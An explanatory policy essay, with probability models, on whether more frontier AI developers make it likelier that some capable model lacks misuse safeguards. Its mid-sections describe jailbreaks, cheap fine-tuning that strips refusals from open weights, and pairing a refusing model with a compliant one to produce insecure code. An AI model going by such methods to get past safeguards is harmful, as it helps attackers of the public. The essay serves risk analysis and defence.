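# The number of frontier language model developers and the chance that some model lacks misuse safeguards

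## Safeguards against misuse and the claim about many developers

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text that can answer questions, write software and work through technical problems. The best of these models know enough to help a virologist or a network engineer, and the same knowledge can help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's network. Developers therefore add misuse safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop people from using a model to cause serious harm. Most of the attention goes to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern.

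Each company chooses its own safeguards, and someone who is refused by one model can try another. Some writers on AI policy infer that overall protection against misuse is about as strong as the safeguards on the least protected capable model, and that having more companies makes a poorly protected model more likely. This inference combines several claims that need different evidence.

A frontier model is a general-purpose language model that is among the most capable available at a given time. A developer is an organisation that trains its own model and decides on its safeguards, so firms that adapt or resell another company's model do not count. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the United States mostly offer hosted models, which users can reach only through servers that the developer or its partners control. Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have released open-weight models. A model's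 weights are the numbers it learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

### How the safeguards work

Filtering the training data is the earliest safeguard. The developer removes documents on topics such as the engineering of pathogens, so that the model never learns the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from about 24,000 specialist documents, then searched their training text for those terms. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained too few of the terms to raise concern and were kept without further checks. In the fuller version of the filter, a small classifier then read the rest and identified the documents that dealt with the unwanted topics. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the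 computation used for training. The resulting models knew much less about dangerous biology, and the researchers detected no loss in other areas.

Filtering has two limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, points out that the same virology supports both vaccine design and the modification of pathogens, so a thorough filter also makes the model worse at legitimate science. Filtering also limits only what the model has memorised. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for instance through a search tool.

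Refusal training begins after the model has acquired its general abilities. The developer trains it to imitate examples of polite refusals to harmful requests, then rewards the kinds of answer that human raters (or another AI system) prefer. This changes how the model tends to respond but doesn't remove its underlying knowledge, which is why jailbreaks are possible. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards, such as rephrasing a request, breaking it into innocent-looking steps or setting it in another context. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers can train the model against each technique as it appears, but too much of this training makes the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

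Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs during use and block harmful content. A classifier can be a second language model instructed to judge the text, or a smaller model trained for the job. A variant that uses less computation, the linear probe, checks the main model's internal calculations for patterns that tend to accompany harmful answers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic's trained classifiers withstood universal jailbreaks through thousands of hours of human attack. Classifiers do worse when an attacker spreads a project over many harmless-looking requests or several accounts.

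Account monitoring partly addresses that. The developer keeps logs, looks for patterns across many conversations, sends doubtful cases to human reviewers and bans offenders. This is slow and raises privacy problems. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), CBS News described a recent case in which people had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Anthropic could detect and ban the accounts because Claude is a hosted model.

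Restricted access limits who can use a model. A developer can check users' identities, release a new model to a small group before the public, or reserve a less guarded version for people such as verified vaccine researchers.

### What publishing the weights removes

| Safeguard | When it acts | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Before training | Stays in the model; retraining on the missing material can restore the ability |
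| Refusal training | After general training, before release | Comes with the model; brief retraining removes it |
| Classifiers | During use | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Account monitoring and bans | During and after use | The original developer has no accounts to watch |
| Restricted access | Before use | Anyone can download the model |

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs the model elsewhere can leave out the safeguards that ran on the developer's servers. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), write that such safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that publication gives up the power to control access, monitor use or withdraw a release. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management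 Framework* is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own models. Publication is also permanent, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

Safeguards inside the weights differ in how much further training it takes to remove them. Refusal training is easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which several hundred steps of further training, often fewer, defeated the existing protections, and Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on benign data can accidentally weaken refusals. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data held out far longer, resisting 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on some 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biological text, more than ten times as much as the alternatives withstood.

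That is less durable than it sounds, because a retraining run of that length costs about 50 dollars in rented computing, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their own experiment used specialised models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They left viral proteins out of the training data, confirmed that the models got worse at predicting them, then retrained the models on the missing proteins. Even for the largest model, with three billion parameters (weights), recovery cost at most about 80 dollars.

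Both figures apply to an attacker who already has the right data and knows how to retrain a model. They also come from small models. In the protein experiment, recovery took roughly three to six times as much computation at three billion parameters as at 650 million, and Z.AI has released a model with a trillion. Neither experiment could measure whether the computation needed keeps rising over that range. Tse and colleagues add that running the largest open models takes serious hardware and expertise, so they expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. The hardware requirement is reassuring, but the difficulty of retraining is less so, because one person who strips a model's safeguards can share the modified copy with everybody else.

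### What counts as inadequate

A model needs safeguards against misuse only if it is capable of helping with an attack. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, a company can show either that its model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the model is safe despite having them. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies argued that their models lacked such capabilities. Between May and August of that year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that its most powerful models might have biological capabilities that could substantially help extremists, and their case for safety then depended on safeguards.

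That August, OpenAI again relied on limited capability rather than refusals in its safety argument for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers assumed users would strip the model's refusals. They retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. The retrained model still fell short of OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had placed below its "High" level of biological risk.

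For the claim about many developers, a model's safeguards are inadequate if the model can give serious help with harm and a motivated person without rare skill can get past the safeguards cheaply. This excludes a weak old model that never refuses and a powerful one that only a specialist team can break at great expense. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) similarly treats capability as the upper limit of the threat and how readily the model complies as what matters below that limit.

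"Cheaply" and "serious" leave room for disagreement about which safeguards are adequate. The standard also gets harder to meet over time, so refusal training that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's, even if it works just as well. Tse and colleagues want open-weight developers to react to warning signs at a lower level of capability than hosted developers, because a hosted developer that misjudges a model's abilities can tighten its classifiers the next day, while nobody can do that for published weights.

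### How the claim took shape

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described an early version of this claim in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which they called the "Proliferation Problem". They argued that because training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time and running one cost vastly less, far more people could afford to misuse such a model than to build it. Those people could get the capability if a developer published the weights, someone stole them, or another developer produced an equally good model. From the record, they judged that the last of these commonly happened within one to two years.

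Anderljung and colleagues give three examples, which they warn are not necessarily typical. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week other people had posted them on public websites. A Stanford group then spent less than 600 dollars on an imitation of ChatGPT, which it made by training LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model (training one model on another's outputs is called distillation). These cases are mostly evidence about capability, not safeguards. When DeepMind caught up with GPT-3, one more company had the ability and was free to guard it well or badly, and we can't infer which it did from how quickly it caught up.

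*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) links the number of developers to the state of the safeguards. Training costs fall over time. GPT-3 cost at least 4.6 million dollars in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more organisations can afford to train capable models, and their decisions become more varied. Some will release models without safeguards, perhaps because safeguards make the product worse. Laws in some countries will not help much if other countries stay permissive.

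This is plausible but thinly supported. Bernardi and colleagues give one example, the French company Mistral, which released some model weights without safeguards so that users could work out their own moderation. They do not estimate what proportion of developers omit safeguards, and the argument depends on that proportion not falling much as the field grows. If newcomers tended to copy the safeguards of established companies, ten more developers could add very little variety in safeguards.

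The most recent version of the claim, in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), considers an attacker who tries other models after one refuses. The attacker continues until they give up, security staff notice them, or a model breaks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that had just measured a more than hundredfold spread in the cost of breaking four hosted models, concludes that security depends greatly on the "weakest collection of reachable, frontier models". This wording is more careful than the slogan about the weakest link because it accounts for both access and the number of weak models. A model that only vetted customers can use is barely reachable, and several weak models give an attacker more chances than one does, at least while each failed attempt carries some risk of detection. The developer of an open-weight model cannot detect attempts made on the attacker's own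 machine.

### Three questions

Put together, the argument runs from more developers, through more varied choices, to a weak model that attackers find and use. It answers to three separate questions:

1. Existence: is there a capable model with inadequate safeguards?
2. Delay: how long after the leading models does it appear?
3. Added harm: how much harm does it make possible beyond what people could already do?

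The claim that some model lacks misuse safeguards is true at a given level of capability once one such model is available. Another careless developer at that level doesn't change the answer. But capabilities keep rising, so the claim has to be assessed again for each generation of models. It can be true at the level models reached a year ago but not yet at this month's level.

Over long periods, it is therefore more informative to ask how long a capability takes to appear in a model without safeguards. This delay depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a given group of later models. O'Brien and colleagues cite a lag of six to twelve months for open-weight models as a group, while Maiwald and colleagues cite a few months. The delay is at least as long as the lag, but it may be longer because the first model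 to catch up may be well guarded. Software companies can use the delay to fix flaws, and DNA suppliers can use it to improve the screening of orders, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related threats.

Of the three, added harm is the hardest to infer from the number of developers. Bernardi and colleagues describe a causal chain of five steps: development of a capability, its diffusion to users, a harmful use, an initial harm and the wider impact. A count of weak models covers the first two steps. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) illustrates the gap between diffusion and harmful use. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, found that models stripped of their safeguards are plentiful and easy to download, but apart from one extremist chatbot, it found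 no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used them. That finding is only limited reassurance, because misuse of a downloaded model leaves few traces.

The harm from a model without safeguards also depends on what attackers can already use. AI Lab Watch argues that a developer only has to keep its model from helping attackers beyond what open weights, poorly safeguarded models and stolen models already provide. On that view, the first poorly safeguarded model at a new level of capability does most of the damage, and later ones add little. On similar reasoning, the 2025 safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each contained a competitor clause, which let the company relax its safeguards if a rival had released a comparable model without them. One release without safeguards could therefore lead other developers to relax theirs.

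The three answers can move in opposite directions. One more open-weight developer makes it more likely that a capable, poorly safeguarded model exists, and probably means that one appears sooner. But the developer's release also gives hospitals and small software firms a model they can run on their own machines to find and fix weaknesses. Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits of open weights, and it reduces the harm that an attacker with the same model can do.

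## The arithmetic of adding developers

The argument of Bernardi and colleagues that more developers bring more varied decisions about safeguards has a simple mathematical core. Take $n$ developers whose models have reached some level of capability, and let $p_i$ be the chance that developer $i$'s model has inadequate safeguards. The chance that its safeguards are adequate is $1-p_i$. If the developers are independent, meaning that how one turned out gives no information about the others, the chance that all of them have adequate safeguards is the product of these terms. In every other case at least one model is poorly guarded, and the chance of that is

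$$P = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

When every developer has the same $p$, this becomes $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1$, the result is 34 per cent for four developers, 65 per cent for ten and 88 per cent for twenty. The 10 per cent is illustrative, as are the other probabilities, delays and budgets in the calculations below.

Each new developer multiplies the chance of having no poorly guarded model by 0.9, so each adds less than the one before to the chance of having at least one. The first developer adds 10 percentage points, the tenth about 4 and the twentieth a little over 1. Once a poorly guarded model exists, the chance is 100 per cent, though another may still add harm, depending on how attackers choose between models.

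The result depends on which companies count as developers. A company whose model is too weak to help an attacker has a $p_i$ of about zero. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper on open-weight AI, points out that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ substantially in capability and risk. Counting developers also ignores how many models each one releases. A company that releases four models a year has four chances to get its safeguards wrong, but those chances are far from independent because the same people make the decisions each time.

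The formula also assumes that $p$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. If $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.05 as the field grew from ten developers to twenty, the chance of a poorly guarded model would barely change, from about 65 to 64 per cent. Competition between developers could raise or lower $p$, depending on the incentives it creates.

### Shared causes

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Developers can adopt the same safeguard methods and answer to the same laws. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that different models might also share flaws because their training data overlap heavily and developers may train new models on text that other models generated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) adds that separately built models seem to process information in similar ways, so even models that look independent may share vulnerabilities.

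The beta-binomial model is a standard way to represent this. It gives all the developers the same $p$ but treats the value of $p$ as unknown, with a spread of possible values described by two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average value of $p$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the correlation between any two developers is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. The chance of at least one poorly guarded model is then

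$$P = 1-\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{\beta+k}{\alpha+\beta+k}$$

An average of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5 correspond to $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$. The chance that at least one of ten developers has inadequate safeguards is then 26 per cent, compared with 65 per cent if the developers were independent. If one developer has inadequate safeguards, the chance that another does too rises from 10 per cent to 55. If the first developer's safeguards are adequate, the chance for the next falls to 5 per cent.

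| Developers | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 30% | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 26% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 67% | 31% | 10% |

*Chance of at least one poorly guarded model when each developer has an illustrative 10 per cent chance of producing one.*

Correlation lowers the chance that at least one of the ten developers has inadequate safeguards, but the expected number that do is still one in every column. When at least one developer has inadequate safeguards, the average number that do is nearly four at a correlation of 0.5, compared with about one and a half under independence. The lower chance also depends on holding the average $p$ fixed. A newly discovered jailbreak that works on every developer's models is also a shared cause, but it raises every developer's $p$ at once.

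Dependence can also work the other way. Suppose the market for a model that refuses nothing is big enough for only one company, and the first to enter deters the others. Each of ten developers might have a 10 per cent chance of being that company, but one of them certainly will be. An average of 10 per cent across ten developers is therefore compatible with anything from a 10 to a 100 per cent chance that at least one has poor safeguards, and we can't tell where in that range the chance lies without knowing why developers end up with poor safeguards.

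### Unequal developers

Developers also differ in $p$, and for a given average $p$ those differences raise the chance that some model is poorly guarded. The chance that every developer's model is adequately guarded is the product of the developers' individual chances, and for a fixed average that product is largest when the chances are all equal.

Modest differences between developers hardly change the chance that at least one model lacks safeguards. If five developers have $p = 0.01$ and five have $p = 0.19$, the average is still 0.1 and the chance rises from 65 per cent to 67. But if nine developers are very careful and the tenth has $p = 0.9$, the average is again 0.1 and the chance is 91 per cent, nearly all of it due to the tenth developer.

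Differences between developers are easy to confuse with uncertainty about the whole industry, which lowers the chance that some model lacks safeguards instead of raising it. Suppose that all ten developers have the same $p$, which is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19. The chance is then 49 per cent. It is lower than for the mixed group because there is an even chance that none of the developers is careless, whereas the mixed group always includes some who are. Someone who puts a best guess for $p$ into the simple formula without allowing for this uncertainty will therefore get too high an answer.

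Differences between developers matter most when judging a new entrant. One entrant with $p = 0.9$ creates a 90 per cent chance of a poorly guarded model. Ten entrants with $p = 0.01$ create a chance of just under 10 per cent, and it would take about 230 of them to reach 90 per cent. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to the risk without some information about who they are.

### How soon the first unprotected release comes

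More developers can also bring the first unprotected release forward. Suppose that each developer will eventually release a model at the given level of capability without adequate safeguards, and that its delay after the leading model follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 months. The chance of a release in the coming week then doesn't depend on how long the wait has already been. The chance that one developer has not made such a release after $t$ months is $e^{-t/12}$. For $n$ independent developers, the chance that none of them has is $e^{-nt/12}$, so the delay before the first such release is also exponentially distributed, with a mean of $12/n$ months.

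The expected wait is therefore three months with four developers and one month with twelve. Adding twelve more shortens the wait by only another two weeks. These are averages, and actual waits vary widely. With four developers, there is a 14 per cent chance that nobody has made such a release after six months.

Training a model that matches the leader takes time, so a follower's chance of releasing one isn't constant from the first day. Suppose no follower can match the leader in under six months, and the rest of the delay is exponential with a mean of six months, so a developer still takes a year on average. With $n$ developers, the expected first release then comes after $6+6/n$ months, which is 7.5 months for four developers and 6.5 for twelve. Tripling the number of developers now brings the release forward by one month, instead of two under a constant chance, and no number of developers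 can bring it below six months. If the minimum delay is long, the measured lag between leaders and followers matters more than the number of followers.

Shared events also weaken the effect of adding developers. A newly published training method, for example, might let every follower catch up at once. If half of each developer's monthly chance of a release comes from such events and half from its own progress, the expected wait with $n$ developers is $24/(n+1)$ months. That is 4.8 months for four developers and 1.8 for twelve, both longer than if releases were independent.

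It is also pessimistic to assume that every developer eventually makes an unprotected release. Suppose instead that each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of ever making one, and that those who do take 12 months on average. The chance of at least one such release is then 65 per cent overall, as in the first calculation, and 48 per cent within the first year.

### An attacker with a budget

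A poorly guarded model matters to the extent that it gives an attacker better help than they could get elsewhere. Suppose an attacker has a fixed amount of money, time and skill, and picks the best source of help within those limits. Using a hosted model mainly requires the effort to get past its safeguards, while using an open-weight model mainly requires the hardware and expertise to run and alter it.

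| Source of help | Usefulness to the attacker (0 to 10) | Cost of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and web search | 3 | Nothing |
| Old open-weight model that never refuses | 2 | Nothing |
| Recent open-weight model | 6 | 2,000 dollars |
| Leading hosted model | 9 | 50,000 dollars |

*Illustrative figures.*

An attacker with 500 dollars uses textbooks and web search. One with 5,000 dollars uses the recent open-weight model, and one with 100,000 dollars breaks into the leading hosted model. The old model has the worst safeguards but makes no difference, because free alternatives are better. The weakest safeguards determine the risk only when the model behind them is more useful than what attackers already have.

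A new developer changes the outcome for only some attackers. Suppose one releases a model with a usefulness of 6 that costs 100 dollars to misuse. The attacker with 500 dollars can now use a model with a usefulness of 6 instead of 3, but nothing changes for the two richer attackers. Suppose instead that the leading hosted developer improves its safeguards until they cost 200,000 dollars to break. The richest attacker then switches to the recent open-weight model, so the usefulness available to that attacker falls only from 9 to 6.

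The release of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss probably did little to raise the highest capability available from open models. OpenAI concluded that it might add some new biological risk but did not significantly advance the frontier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of practical know-how in biology, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. An attacker who wanted that kind of help from an open model in August 2025 already had several to choose from. But this evidence comes from one kind of test at one level of capability, and OpenAI expected that even small open models might reach its "High" risk level if progress continued.

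Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, offer a more formal model in which the attacker's budget is time. They have in mind a novice with little relevant experience and less than 30,000 dollars, who spends at least two weeks on an attempt. Expected annual harm is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ is the chance of success after $t$ days of work, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. Safeguards are treated as a delay. An attacker who could make $r$ useful requests to an unguarded model in $r/Q$ days needs $r/Q+E(r)$ days to reach the same chance of success with a safeguarded model, where $E(r)$ is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards. The added risk from releasing a model is $R$ with the model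 minus $R$ without it.

Clymer and colleagues built this for one model, but it extends to several. Among equally capable models, an attacker who knows about all of them will use the one with the smallest $E(r)$. Suppose an attacker needs 60 days with an unguarded model and will give up after 100. Safeguards that add 80 days defeat this attacker, who would need 140. If the safeguards on another company's equally capable model add only 10 days, the attacker finishes in 70, and the first company's safeguards make no difference in this case.

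Competitor clauses rely on the same subtraction, because a rival's unguarded model has already raised $R$ before the new release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to show why this is odd. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can correctly argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, although precautions at all five would have saved the worker. Some courts would hold every mine liable anyway. Five developers with equally poor safeguards are in a similar position.

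Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes a fixed number of attempts, but more people might try if an unguarded model became well known. Unlike the at-least-one formula, though, it accounts for how long a poorly guarded model stays available. In a simulation with example inputs, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all of a model's safeguards, and the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit because attempts take time. The developer of a hosted model can use those months to repair the safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a lapse of the same size matters more in an open-weight model.

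### Attackers who do not search

All this assumes that attackers know the options and switch freely between them. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, doubt both assumptions. An attacker may not realise that a rival developer's model would help, particularly if nobody has published information about its dangerous abilities. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted model to an open-weight one can be difficult for someone who has never run a model. Williams and colleagues suggest that some attackers will use a well-known model even though a less famous one would serve them better.

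For attackers who use the model they already have, the risk depends on the average strength of safeguards, weighted by market share, rather than on the weakest safeguards available. If a new unguarded model attracts 1 per cent of users, it reaches about 1 per cent of these attackers. If the developer with half the market drops its safeguards, about half of these attackers gain an unguarded model, even if an equally capable one has been available elsewhere for a year. A developer that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has none can therefore increase the total harm.

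Most attackers presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose one of ten models is poorly guarded and an attacker tries three at random before giving up. The chance of finding it is 30 per cent. If ten more developers join, each with one well-guarded model, the chance drops to 15 per cent, so more developers can reduce the risk from this kind of attacker. The effect is probably weak, since people who want an unguarded model can ask others where to find one.

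How much a new release adds to the risk of misuse probably depends heavily on the mix of attackers. Impulsive people with little technical knowledge may never look beyond a familiar chatbot, so the safeguards on the most popular products are the main limit on what they can do. Organised groups have the resources to search for the most capable model with poor safeguards. A new release could therefore help organised groups substantially without changing how impulsive people behave.

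### Combining models

Attackers can also combine models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired capable models that refused harmful requests with less capable ones that usually complied. On a task that involved writing insecure software, one pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while neither model alone exceeded about 3 per cent. The pair combined the capable model's skill with the other's willingness to comply, so nobody needed to break the capable model's safeguards.

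The improvement was smaller for other pairs. With help, one of the less capable models went from succeeding about 25 per cent of the time to 50 per cent, and another went only from 25 per cent to 31. Jones and colleagues used one AI system to write the programming problems and another to judge success, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Success generally rose as either model became more capable, which suggests that the problem won't go away as models improve. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a well-guarded model can raise the risk from other models.

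These findings weaken the rule that a poorly guarded model matters only if it is capable enough, because a model that is useless to an attacker on its own may be useful alongside a better one. The at-least-one formula can therefore give too low a figure, since it counts developers individually and leaves out combinations of their models. Four models make 6 possible pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. Most pairs will give an attacker nothing extra, and pairs that share a model are hardly independent, so it would be wrong to put those numbers into the formula. But a developer that tests only its own model can't tell which pairs are dangerous, and that may change whenever another company releases a model.

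### The opposite danger of few developers

Having few developers also creates a risk, because a flaw in a widely used model affects everyone who depends on it. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a single point of failure. A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now underpin services in health care, finance and education, so one vulnerability can cause trouble in several sectors at once. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as one way AI could threaten the whole financial system.

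If flaws occur independently, adding developers makes it more likely that some users are affected but much less likely that all are. Suppose that developers have equal numbers of users and that each has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With one developer, there is a 10 per cent chance that everybody is affected. With four, there is a 34 per cent chance that somebody is affected, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that everybody is. On average, 10 per cent of users are affected, however many developers there are.

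Adding developers makes misuse easier for an attacker who searches across models, because one flawed model is enough. It also protects a hospital that can switch suppliers, since the hospital needs only one sound model.

If ten developers' flaws are correlated at 0.5 rather than independent, the chance of at least one poorly guarded model falls from 65 per cent to 26, but the chance that all ten are poorly guarded rises from one in ten billion to about 1.3 per cent. Similarity therefore removes most of the protection that a variety of suppliers would otherwise give. Little is known about how similar today's models are in this respect, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure.

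Most of this literature is about outages, biases and security holes in services that people rely on, and it only partly applies to misuse. If everyone used one hosted model, a universal jailbreak would give every attacker the best help available on the same day, but the developer could also end that help for all of them with a single fix.

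## How rivalry changes each developer's choices

In the calculations so far, each developer's chance of having inadequate safeguards stayed the same as the number of developers grew. But safeguards cost money and can annoy customers, so how much a developer spends on them may depend on what its rivals do. Several formal models predict that more rivals make each developer less careful, though a few suggest the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who suffers when a language model causes harm and whether customers would notice.

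### Racing to be first

In a race to build the first very powerful AI, a team can get ahead by neglecting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a game between $n$ teams. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

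A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is the team's "enmity" towards the rival. At $e=0$ the team doesn't mind which of them succeeds, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. $\mu$ measures how much capability matters. When $\mu$ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so teams gain little by taking fewer safety precautions.

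Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each extra win is worth $es$ to it. Against that, it now runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

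$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if $\mu$ is at least $en$. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the precautions that each one takes. A team in a crowded race has a smaller chance of winning to put at risk, while cutting corners improves its chances by as much as before.

If each team knows its own capability $x$ but not its rivals', its equilibrium level of precaution is $s = x/(en-e+1)$, up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows.

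| What each team knows | Two teams, $\mu=1$ | Five teams, $\mu=1$ | Two teams, $\mu=4$ | Five teams, $\mu=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

*Chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

Adding teams lowers the danger in only one of these comparisons, the one where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. This exception matters little because, at this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when $\mu$ is above about 3.8, and at that point the chance of disaster is already only about 5 per cent.

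The race is bad for the competitors too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, gives a formula for each firm's expected payoff when all capabilities are public. With five firms, an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu=1$, that payoff is about 0.2. It would be 0.6 if all five took full precautions, but no firm can reach that payoff by taking precautions on its own.

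### From accidents to misuse

The disasters in this game are accidents with the winner's own system, not misuse. Applying the result to misuse safeguards therefore requires more assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

The score $c-s$ is accurate only if safeguards put a developer at a real disadvantage. Some do, since classifiers use extra computation and needless refusals drive users away. But the score overstates the disadvantage from a safeguard that burdens a developer as little as O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter.

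Caution in these models also depends on the developer suffering from the harm it causes. In the game, a disaster wipes out the payoff of the team that caused it, which gives each team a strong reason to be careful. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later race model, also places the risk on the developer that ignores safety, and treats harm to others separately. When someone misuses a language model, most of the victims have nothing to do with the company that trained it. The company may lose some reputation or face a lawsuit, but it probably loses much less than developers do in these models, so the models may overstate how careful it will be.

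The biggest difference is that only the winner's precautions count in the game. Companies that lose the race for the best language model still release what they have, and an attacker can use it. This undermines the one case in which extra teams reduced the danger. The weak teams that took risks in that case were harmless because they lost, but a weak developer with poor safeguards adds to the risk of misuse if its model is capable enough to help an attacker. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, offers some support for the idea that developers who fall behind take more risks. A laboratory game is very different from a company's release decision, but the result suggests looking for weak safeguards among the companies trying to catch up.

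A newer model, by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets companies choose their speed instead of their safety. A catastrophe destroys every company's future profits, but each company considers only its own loss. It also wants to arrive early, because a head start improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan calculates how far one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a company accepts it:

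$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start helps, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the paper's worked example, the required reduction is 5.0 per cent a month with two companies, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two companies to 75 with three and 81 with four. The 75 per cent is an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures aren't forecasts.

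That calculation also assumes that the danger from each company shrinks as the number of companies grows, so an industry moving at a given speed is as dangerous with two companies as with ten. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may each slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five. More rivals could therefore make the whole industry more dangerous even if they made each developer somewhat more cautious.

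The model covers loss of control over AI but not misuse, and this omission matters most for its result on openness. If every company immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, none could get ahead and they would have no reason to race. But publication would also help any developer that doesn't use safeguards.

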